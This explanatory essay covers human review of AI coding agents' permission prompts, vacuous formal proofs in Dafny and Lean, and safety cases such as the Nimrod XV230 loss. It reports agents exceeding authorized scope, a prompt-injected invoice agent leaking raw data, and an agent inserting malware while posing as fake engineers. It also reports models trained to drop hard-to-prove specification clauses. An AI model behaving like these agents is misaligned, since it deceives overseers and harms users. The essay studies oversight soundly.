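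Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, since it reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But it has also reported that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. It called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still advises people to review changes to such infrastructure themselves. The experiment did not measure that kind of careful review.

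Auto mode has since become the default for Claude Code's terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, which at least brings people in when there is already a reason for suspicion.

### Approved prompts, rejected plans and permissive rules

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are inattentive, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if dangerous commands were rare. The approval rate is worrying only when considered with the experiment, which shows how people respond to commands they should refuse.

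The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which shows that people read plans and are willing to send them back. The figure does not measure how often they catch dangerous steps, because a developer may reject a plan that would take too long or because they prefer another design, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans as a test. A plan is also easier to judge than a command, since it describes an outcome in ordinary language and the developer knows what outcome they want.

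Many developers have switched off most of the prompts. An allow-rule tells Claude Code to run a type of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. Some rules allow any command. Others allow any command that starts with `python`, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them to another computer. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have the first kind of rule and another 43% have the second, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The total is therefore between 24% and 48% of users. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

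A command covered by one of these rules skips the approval step. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules because otherwise the commands most able to do damage would bypass the classifier.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, a prompt had appeared but didn't tell the user what the command would do. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped.

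In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. A tool that treats repeated approvals as a sign of trust and offers to stop asking may therefore be basing a permanent rule on approvals that people gave out of fatigue.

### Limits that only the user knows

The classifier does much worse when an action's safety depends on what the user meant but didn't say. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The classifier missed 70.3% of those that reached it.

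In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated these tasks with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones, for a *J* of 0.09. Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of their agents' out-of-scope actions.

In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't state this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a check could not have enforced them.

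When Yang, Zhou and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, the checkers did far better on the same recorded actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from those above because the classifier judged the actions again.) The agents improved too, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

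This is close to a best case, because the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key. Real users will forget some limits, and nobody has tested the effect of incomplete statements. But the result shows that the user should specify whose files they mean, since only they know, and they can do it once, before the work starts. If the agent instead asks them to approve 50 deletion commands, they have to work out the owner of every file from its name.

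Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers already set limits in advance and plan the task with the agent, as well as watching it run and reviewing the result.

### What an approver needs to see

Some approvals must wait until the agent is about to act, and what the approval prompt shows then matters a lot. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user says that the outside auditor may receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is harmless. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier step and the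 user's original instruction.

In the study, 80 volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The *J* column below is calculated from the two approval rates.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | *J* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 | 16.3 s |
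| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 | 33.2 s |

The last version of the screen quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact transfer, and states the combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and the reviewer can open the recorded events behind it. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

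Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them may have helped further, but the gain is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals fell by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The new layout also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each layout.

These reviewers had good reason to stay alert because half of what they saw was unsafe, and twelve decisions were too few to tire them. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and few developers would keep that up, so better prompts also have to be less frequent.

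For the refund shop, a poor prompt would be "Approve refund of $60 on order 48210077?" A better one would add that the customer paid $60, the shop refunded $60 last week, and approving this one would bring total refunds to $120. Ordinary code should take those facts from the order and payment records, not from the agent's summary.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. Deleting a file that has a backup deserves less attention than deleting the only copy, though the two commands may look identical.

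Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the second group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the first.

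Participants mostly used the rules to postpone decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan's counts imply that they blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, while the group that had to decide on every action blocked about 60%. A third group, which relied on an automated reviewer, fell between the two. People can thus do much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, and no worse than an automated check, at least over a short day in which more than a third of the actions are suspect.

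### The student who caught a malicious change

Human review worked under pressure in a July 2026 incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of models that had open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for approval of the code.

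AISI credits a human maintainer with refusing the change. Reuters (2026) found that a student with no role in the project had warned the maintainer. Sinan Can Demir was looking for projects to contribute to when he noticed hidden malware in a proposed change to a network scanner called myNetwork, and he posted a warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then agreed with itself from a second account that supposedly belonged to a German engineer. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to confirm his suspicions and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

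Unlike a developer facing a fiftieth permission prompt, Demir had chosen to look at this change, could read the code itself, and had no deadline that depended on approving it. He could also get a second opinion. The maintainer's approval was a real gate, too, since the code could not enter the project without it.

One success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and the maintainer might have approved the change if Demir hadn't been looking for work that week. AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases, which depended on human vigilance and had no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

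### How agents wear down the people who oversee them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users' vigilance will decline if agents keep their present design. Users have to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that a plan faithfully describes what the agent will do. As the agent takes over more of the work, users also get less practice at it and become less able to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine improves.

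Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder.

Some of these steps have stronger evidence than others. The results from Anthropic's testers are consistent with fatigue within a session, but each person did only one session, so the experiment can't show whether skills decay over months. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about long-term decay on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of chatbot use and developers' own reports. They present the feedback loop as a risk and give no measured example of it.

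The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize partway through a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Even without training, Yan's participants blocked a fair share of the overreach.

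Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction at important moments.** The reviewer records their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as what assumption the approval rests on.
- **Choosing which decisions need a person.** The agent works freely within set limits, programs check whatever needs no judgement, and the person reviews related actions as a batch.
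- **Monitoring the reviewer.** The organization looks for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.
- **Training.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and learn to notice when their attention is slipping.
- **Scheduling.** Breaks, rotation and shifts limit how long anyone reviews.
- **Role design.** The reviewer has the right expertise, does not benefit from approving the work, and faces no output target that punishes a careful refusal.

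Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining these but do not test the combination. Anthropic's figures suggest that scheduling alone would achieve little. Even if breaks had kept every tester as alert as at the start of a session, the testers would have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Choosing more carefully which decisions to give reviewers looks more promising, because it reduces the number of prompts and leaves time to show the facts that helped Hossain and colleagues' reviewers.

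Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge their performance. Reviewers who know that the system times them may also wait before clicking. A test with a planted error, such as a duplicate refund request that can't trigger a payment, is harder to pass by waiting.

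## Formal proofs of specifications that say too little

A program verifier covers every possible input instead of the few that a tester thinks of. But it proves only that the code meets its specification, so if the specification is too weak to rule out a bug, code with that bug can still have a valid proof.

Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research, has a built-in verifier. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that write Dafny specifications, explains how it works. The programmer writes preconditions, marked `requires`, which state what must be true before the code runs, and postconditions, marked `ensures`, which state what the code guarantees afterwards. Dafny turns the code and these conditions into logical statements and sends them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them all, the code satisfies its postconditions for every input that satisfies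 its preconditions. The solver doesn't accept false statements, though it may fail to prove some true ones.

Suppose an agent writes the shop's refund function in Dafny:

```dafny
method RefundDue(paid: int, refunded: int, days: int)
  returns (due: int)
  requires 0 <= refunded <= paid
  ensures due >= 0
{
  due := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this because 0 is at least 0. The proof holds for every order, even though no customer will ever get a refund. To express the shop's rule, the postcondition would have to be `due == (if days > 30 then 0 else paid - refunded)`, and Dafny would then reject the code. If the agent left out `ensures`, Dafny would still check that the method finishes and avoids errors such as division by zero, but it would prove nothing about the amount.

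### A rule about requests that never arrive

Chip designers ran into this problem in the 1990s. They use model checkers, tools that explore every state a model of the chip can reach and determine whether a formula holds. A typical rule is that the chip eventually serves every request. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, write a version of it as

AG(req ⇒ AF ack)

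Here AG means "in every reachable state", and AF means "eventually, whatever happens next". In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. A chip that never receives a request therefore satisfies the rule, even if the circuit that should send the acknowledgment is missing.

Such a pass is easy to overlook. When a formula fails, the model checker shows the engineer a sequence of steps that breaks it. But Armoni, Fix and colleagues point out in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* that most tools used to return only the verdict for a formula that passed.

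In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa gave a general definition of vacuity. A formula passes vacuously if the system satisfies it and would still satisfy it if some part were replaced by any other formula. On a chip where no requests occur, "every request leads to an acknowledgment" passes, but so would "every request leads to a fire". Beer and colleagues reported that when engineers first verified a new chip, about a fifth of the formulas typically passed vacuously. They added that every such pass revealed a genuine fault in the chip's design, the formula or the modelled environment. Both statements summarize the group's experience rather than the results of a controlled study.

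No tool can try every possible replacement, but if the part occurs only once, it is enough to try the hardest one. In the example, making "eventually an acknowledgment" true more often can only help the formula pass, so the hardest replacement is `false`:

AG(req ⇒ false)

This formula holds only if no reachable state contains a request. If it passes, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker prints a run that contains a request, and the engineer can see that the rule had something to apply to. (For a part that occurs under a negation, the hardest replacement is `true`. Formulas that repeat the same part need more elaborate methods.)

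Armoni and colleagues built vacuity detection into one of Intel's verification tools. One of Intel's formulas had passed only because a wrong assumption about the chip's environment held a signal at a fixed value. They found the checks most useful when engineers had simplified a model to make verification feasible and had accidentally removed something important. The checks require extra runs. For six properties of real processor designs, these took 1.1 to 26 times as long as the original verification, and for a seventh they timed out.

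### Vacuous passes that engineers ignore

*Timed Vacuity* reports that most industrial model-checking tools now include vacuity detection. The hand-written gates in agent software usually have nothing similar. But engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Suppose a rule requires a chip to acknowledge or cancel every request, and the chip acknowledges them all. The words "or cancel" make no difference, so the pass is vacuous under Beer's definition, yet the chip does better than the rule requires. This fits *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, in which Purandare and Somenzi describe a vacuous pass as one where the property could be strengthened and still hold.

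Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, observe that users may wait a long time for vacuity results that turn out to be of no interest. They propose checking only whether the condition that should trigger a rule ever arises. In their experience, a condition that never arises always indicates a problem, and the check adds negligible time. This narrower definition of vacuity covers the chip that receives no requests but not the chip that never cancels one.

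### Verified programs with no stated result

Language models can now write a program, its specification and the hints a verifier needs, and researchers often report how many of the results a verifier accepts. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what that number means. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published pipeline in which a model writes a solution in Dafny and repairs it if the verifier rejects it, and the solution is then translated into Python. The model made ten attempts at each exercise in three benchmarks.

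| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved nothing general about their results. The likely reason is that the example method in the pipeline's prompt has no postcondition either, and is followed by sample inputs and expected outputs in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes that these statements hold during verification and tests them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the metric rather than the pipeline, which worked as its designers had described.

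Acceptance by the verifier was weak evidence of correctness. Of the 1,640 HumanEval attempts, 1,270 passed a stricter set of tests for the same exercises and 370 failed. The verifier rejected only 15 attempts, so it must have accepted at least 355 of those that failed. If those tests are right, the false-pass rate is at least 95.9% and Youden's *J* is at most 0.04, about the same as for the lax refund check. These figures understate Dafny's contribution, because the model could repair rejected code before the final count, and some repairs may have removed real bugs.

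The 94.7% figure is firmer evidence than the 1.9%, since a program with no postcondition can't have a good one. The 1.9% comes from a check that Vempaty and colleagues designed for their own pipeline, which keeps the specification in a separate file. A program passes if at least one of its postconditions names a predicate or function from that file. The check takes less than ten milliseconds, but it only examines names. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` fully specifies a function that doubles a number, yet it fails because it doesn't refer to the other file. A postcondition that names a predicate from the file passes even if that predicate is always true. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference does not prove a specification empty.

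Among the accepted HumanEval programs, those with a postcondition passed the ordinary tests less often than those without one (80.2% compared with 94.2%). The model may have written postconditions mainly for harder exercises, so the difference doesn't show that writing them makes code worse.

### The maximum of a list

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate two different failures with a method that should return the largest number in a list. In the first, the specification file defines a strong predicate called `MaxCorrect`, but the method has no postcondition, so Dafny never compares the method with the predicate. The reference check catches this. In the second, the method does promise `MaxCorrect`, but the definition is too weak:

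```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Given the list [5, 3, 7], this method returns 0. Since 0 is at least 0, the program passes both Dafny and the reference check.

Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline applies the reference check to every component, and some of its verified programs are still wrong. In one set of exercises in the programming language Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) in another. These percentages are shares of the programs that passed verification, not false-pass rates. Weak specifications are a plausible cause, but mistakes in the translation to Rust or faulty tests could also produce these failures, and the study doesn't separate the causes.

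A programmer can also tell Dafny to skip a proof by marking code `{:axiom}` or `{:verify false}`. A pipeline should search for these markers, because they can let unproved code through.

### Testing a specification on wrong answers

A direct way to expose a weak postcondition is to run it on outputs known to be wrong. Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark, does this by turning the postcondition into a small program that should return true for correct outputs and false for incorrect ones. Mutation testing applies the same idea to a test suite.

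The table applies four possible postconditions for the maximum to the list [5, 3, 7].

| Postcondition | 7 (correct) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | True | True | True | True |
| The result is in the list | True | False | True | False |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | True | False | False | True |
| Both of the previous two conditions | True | False | False | False |

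Only the last postcondition defines the maximum. Testing with 0 as the only wrong output would not distinguish the last three rows. The wrong outputs therefore need to be nearly correct, such as a number that is in the list but isn't the largest.

Vempaty and colleagues ran Post2Exe and three companion checks on 1,316 Rust programs that had already verified and passed their hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed all four checks, which cover the precondition, the postcondition, the code and the proof. Because the code had already passed tests and the proofs had verified, most of the other 781 programs probably failed because of their specifications. If so, many of the proofs established less than the exercise required, even though the programs were correct.

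Correct outputs matter too, because a specification can be precise and wrong. Suppose a faulty `Max` returns the first number in the list, and a model reads the code and writes `ensures result == nums[0]`. Dafny can prove this postcondition, which is strong enough to allow only one answer but describes the bug. Checking it against the correct answer, 7, reveals the mistake.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They gave three models 903 wrong C programs from programming contests, along with the task descriptions, and asked for specifications without telling them the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail, but the programs passed verification against 185 of the 1,730 specifications with valid syntax (10.7%). Wang and colleagues classified 111 of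 these specifications as misled by the code and 74 as weak. This split is approximate because their automatic classification method agreed only moderately with human judgement.

The verifier also rejected most correct programs, largely because the models' specifications were hard to prove. With the same kind of input, only 30.6% of valid specifications for correct programs passed, which gives a *J* of 0.20. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning, and leaving it on might have improved the results.

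### Replacing the goal of a finished proof

A specification's assumptions can be flawed as well as its conclusion. Suppose a theorem about refunds assumes that an order arrived both less than 10 days ago and more than 30 days ago. No order can meet both conditions, so the theorem never applies, like the rule about requests, and one can prove from its assumptions that the shop owes the customer $60 or a million dollars.

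*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a much subtler case, found while using AI agents to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The theorem concerned the points in one quarter of the complex plane where a function called the Fresnel integral equals zero. The reference work lists these zeros by their distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed that the list contained every zero and ran strictly from left to right. No such list exists, because there are zeros arbitrarily close to the left edge of the region, so every zero has another to its left.

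The proof compiled, AI judges called the translation faithful, and only one of the methods the study compared found the fault. That method replaces the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, a placeholder that Lean has no facts about, and compiles the proof again. Normally the proof fails, because its steps lead to a particular conclusion. If it still compiles, the same steps would prove any conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. Beer's definition required that a part could be replaced by any other formula, and an arbitrary placeholder covers all those replacements at once.

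This check requires a finished proof. In Dafny, a developer can do something similar by changing the postcondition to `false`. If the method still verifies, its assumptions contradict each other. This would not expose the `Max` method that always returns 0, because that method returns a value and can't satisfy `false`, so verification fails as it should. Finding a weak conclusion requires known wrong answers or a stronger specification to compare it with.

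Mei and Douglas combine their vacuity checks with AI judges and a numerical check, which evaluates a formula at sample points. On 471 statements from their own project, the combination passed 5 of the 289 incorrect ones, while GPT-5.5 as the only judge passed 28. But the combination blocked 45.1% of the correct statements and GPT-5.5 blocked 17.6%, so the combination has a lower *J* (0.53 compared with 0.73). It could still be the better choice for a library of theorems, where other people will build on whatever passes and an expert can review what doesn't.

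The vacuity checks flagged 39 statements in three outside datasets, and 21 of the flags were false alarms. Most of these flags came from datasets without finished proofs, where Mei and Douglas could only test whether a trivial proof method settled the statement. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of goal replacement.

### Weak specifications and trivial ones

A trivial specification, such as `ensures true`, holds for any program. A model in Yan and colleagues' experiments wrote another, `ensures 500 <= 5000`. A weak specification rules out some incorrect programs but not all of them. For example, `result >= 0` rules out a program that returns −1, but the task requires more than that.

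Yan and colleagues trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny code. At first they rewarded a model whenever its output had valid syntax and passed the verifier. They measured quality separately by comparing each specification with a reference. To count as at least as strong, a specification had to meet two conditions, which Dafny itself can check:

1. It allows every input that the reference allows.
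2. For those inputs, its guarantees imply all of the reference's guarantees.

The table gives the results for their largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Training | Passed the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Examples, then reward for passing the verifier | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Examples, then reward for passing and for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

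Rewarding the model for passing raised the pass rate by almost 30 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 3. Yan and colleagues found that models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove. For a program that searched a grid for the cell containing the letter "p", the reference specification guaranteed that the returned cell contained the letter. A model trained only to pass wrote a specification that guaranteed only that each coordinate was at least −1 and less than the size of the grid, which nearly every wrong answer also satisfies.

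They then examined 115 failures from a smaller model whose training had included the reward for strength. They classed 60 as weak, 51 as impossible for Dafny to verify and 4 as trivial. Three of the four were `ensures true`, and the other stated that something equalled itself. A tool that searched for statements true of any program would have found 4 of the 64 specifications that said too little. The proportions could differ for a model trained without that reward, and in Vempaty and colleagues' experiment the usual fault was having no postcondition. Some of the 60 may also be stronger than that label suggests, because errors in running the comparison sometimes caused the failure.

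The comparison depends on the quality of the reference, which in this study came from another language model. In the grid example, the model trained for strength covered the case where the letter doesn't appear, which the reference had left out.

A company would rarely have a reference specification to compare with. But the refund shop has records of past refunds, including some it knows were wrong, and it could check a proposed postcondition against them. `due >= 0` would accept every overpayment in the records. Once someone who knows the policy has settled on a better postcondition, the shop should keep it, like the tests, in a file the agent can't edit.

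## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to AI systems

A proof can cover a function but not an aircraft or an agent pipeline together with the people who run it, so engineers often write a safety case for such systems. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the UK's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

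Suppose the refund shop wants to show that it never refunds the same order twice. Its safety case would have three parts:

- **Claim:** the shop never refunds the same order twice.
- **Evidence:** in a test, the payment tool rejected all 200 duplicate requests.
- **Argument:** every refund goes through the payment tool, so a duplicate that the tool rejects can't be paid.

The argument is the easiest part to neglect. If staff can also issue refunds from an administrator's page that bypasses the tool, the claim is false even though the test results are true. In a real safety case, engineers divide a broad claim such as "the aircraft is safe to fly" into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence, and they often draw the result as a tree.

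Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, described a safety case as how an operator demonstrates to itself that its activities are safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

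### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a fire warning came on 11 minutes after the aircraft had refuelled in flight, and the crew's last radio contact was five minutes later. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

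The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). A training company reprints the review's executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The duct dated from about 1969, and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989.

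Regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

### Three approvals that carried almost no information

The aerospace company BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

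When BAE Systems handed over its reports in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, because Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards still needed work. Haddon-Cave found that each organization nevertheless treated the work as finished.

| Approval | Why it carried little or no information |
|---|---|
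| BAE Systems presented its work as complete | It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified, so its presentation would have sounded much the same if it had closed them all |
| QinetiQ supported sign-off | It had not read any of BAE Systems' reports, so their contents could not affect its decision |
| The project team signed off the work | It had not read the reports carefully or checked them in any other way |

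QinetiQ's representative attended the handover meeting, and QinetiQ based its support on what BAE Systems presented there. Haddon-Cave found that the representative was poorly briefed and that QinetiQ asked no intelligent questions. Three independent reviewers who each missed half of all defective safety cases would together miss only one in eight. For the Nimrod, the second and third approvals relied on the first, so they added almost nothing to it.

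The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". The rating was at least a judgement about the hazard, but Haddon-Cave called its basis "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The team had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

QinetiQ and the project team could have seen that the work was unfinished by counting the open hazards, which requires no knowledge of aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

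### A description that didn't match the aircraft

The Nimrod safety case contained false statements about the aircraft, several of which the Military Aviation Authority lists. Closing every hazard on paper would therefore not have been enough.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
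| The hot-air duct operated only during engine start | It operated routinely throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the ducts' surfaces cooler than the air inside them | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and didn't cover some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had a leak about once a fortnight |

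If the predicted leak rate was for a whole aircraft, a leak every fortnight would require 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night. A clerk with the maintenance records could have found this error. Aircrew or engineers could have corrected the statement about the duct, but very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. The full document was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

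Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption turned writing the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The first 20 years came before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, so they gave little information about the most likely source of the fuel. Later warnings included fuel escaping during refuelling and running back into the fuselage, and a hot-air duct rupturing on another Nimrod in 2004.

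Pressure to save money made careless approval more likely. The ministry's logistics organization had to cut its costs by 20% in five years, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review. The ministry also removed a level of airworthiness oversight above the project team's leader, who told the inquiry about feeling "abandoned".

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", writing them within the armed forces and giving front-line staff a major role. These reforms address the false descriptions, since the people who fly and repair an aircraft know what is in it. But the Military Aviation Authority later found that safety cases were still "all too often" just a store of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim.

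### Whether arguing for safety invites bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineering researcher at MIT, argues that the safety case method itself is at fault. She studied safety cases while advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) opposes making them the basis of American regulation. Her first objection, as she summarized it in a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. An engineer whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe has a reason to stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete.

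Leveson prefers rules that require developers to follow a specific process, and argued in the same thread that such a process prevents anyone from choosing which evidence the regulator receives or leaving out negative evidence. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked in reply why confirmation bias doesn't then affect the designated engineering representatives in civil aviation. These engineers approve technical work on the American regulator's behalf, often while working for the manufacturer.

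Prescribed processes can also be nominal. Meiklejohn's coding agents eventually filed every permit that the build pipeline required, and one of their changes still took the app down. Prescription also works less well for new technology. The Military Aviation Authority points out that Britain's older workplace rules were responses to past accidents and could not keep up with technical change.

The Nimrod accident is weaker evidence against safety cases than some accounts suggest. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* reports that the inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave wrote that they had become "positively dangerous" by creating false security, but in the 2017 speech he also called them "invaluable tools in modern risk management". The Nimrod safety case was written for a 30-year-old design, when a frank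 assessment might have grounded the fleet. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety assurance, reject the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

### Putting the objections into the argument

One response to Leveson is to make authors look for reasons why their own argument might fail. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein built a method called eliminative argumentation around defeaters. Its authors gain confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it, instead of by adding evidence in its favour. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the method's three types of defeater:

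- A **rebutting defeater** gives a reason why the claim might be false.
- An **undermining defeater** gives a reason why the evidence might be unreliable.
- An **undercutting defeater** identifies a gap in the reasoning, so that the evidence could be sound and the conclusion still false.

For the Nimrod, "there is no fire suppression system in this bay" would have been a rebutting defeater that anyone could have checked by looking.

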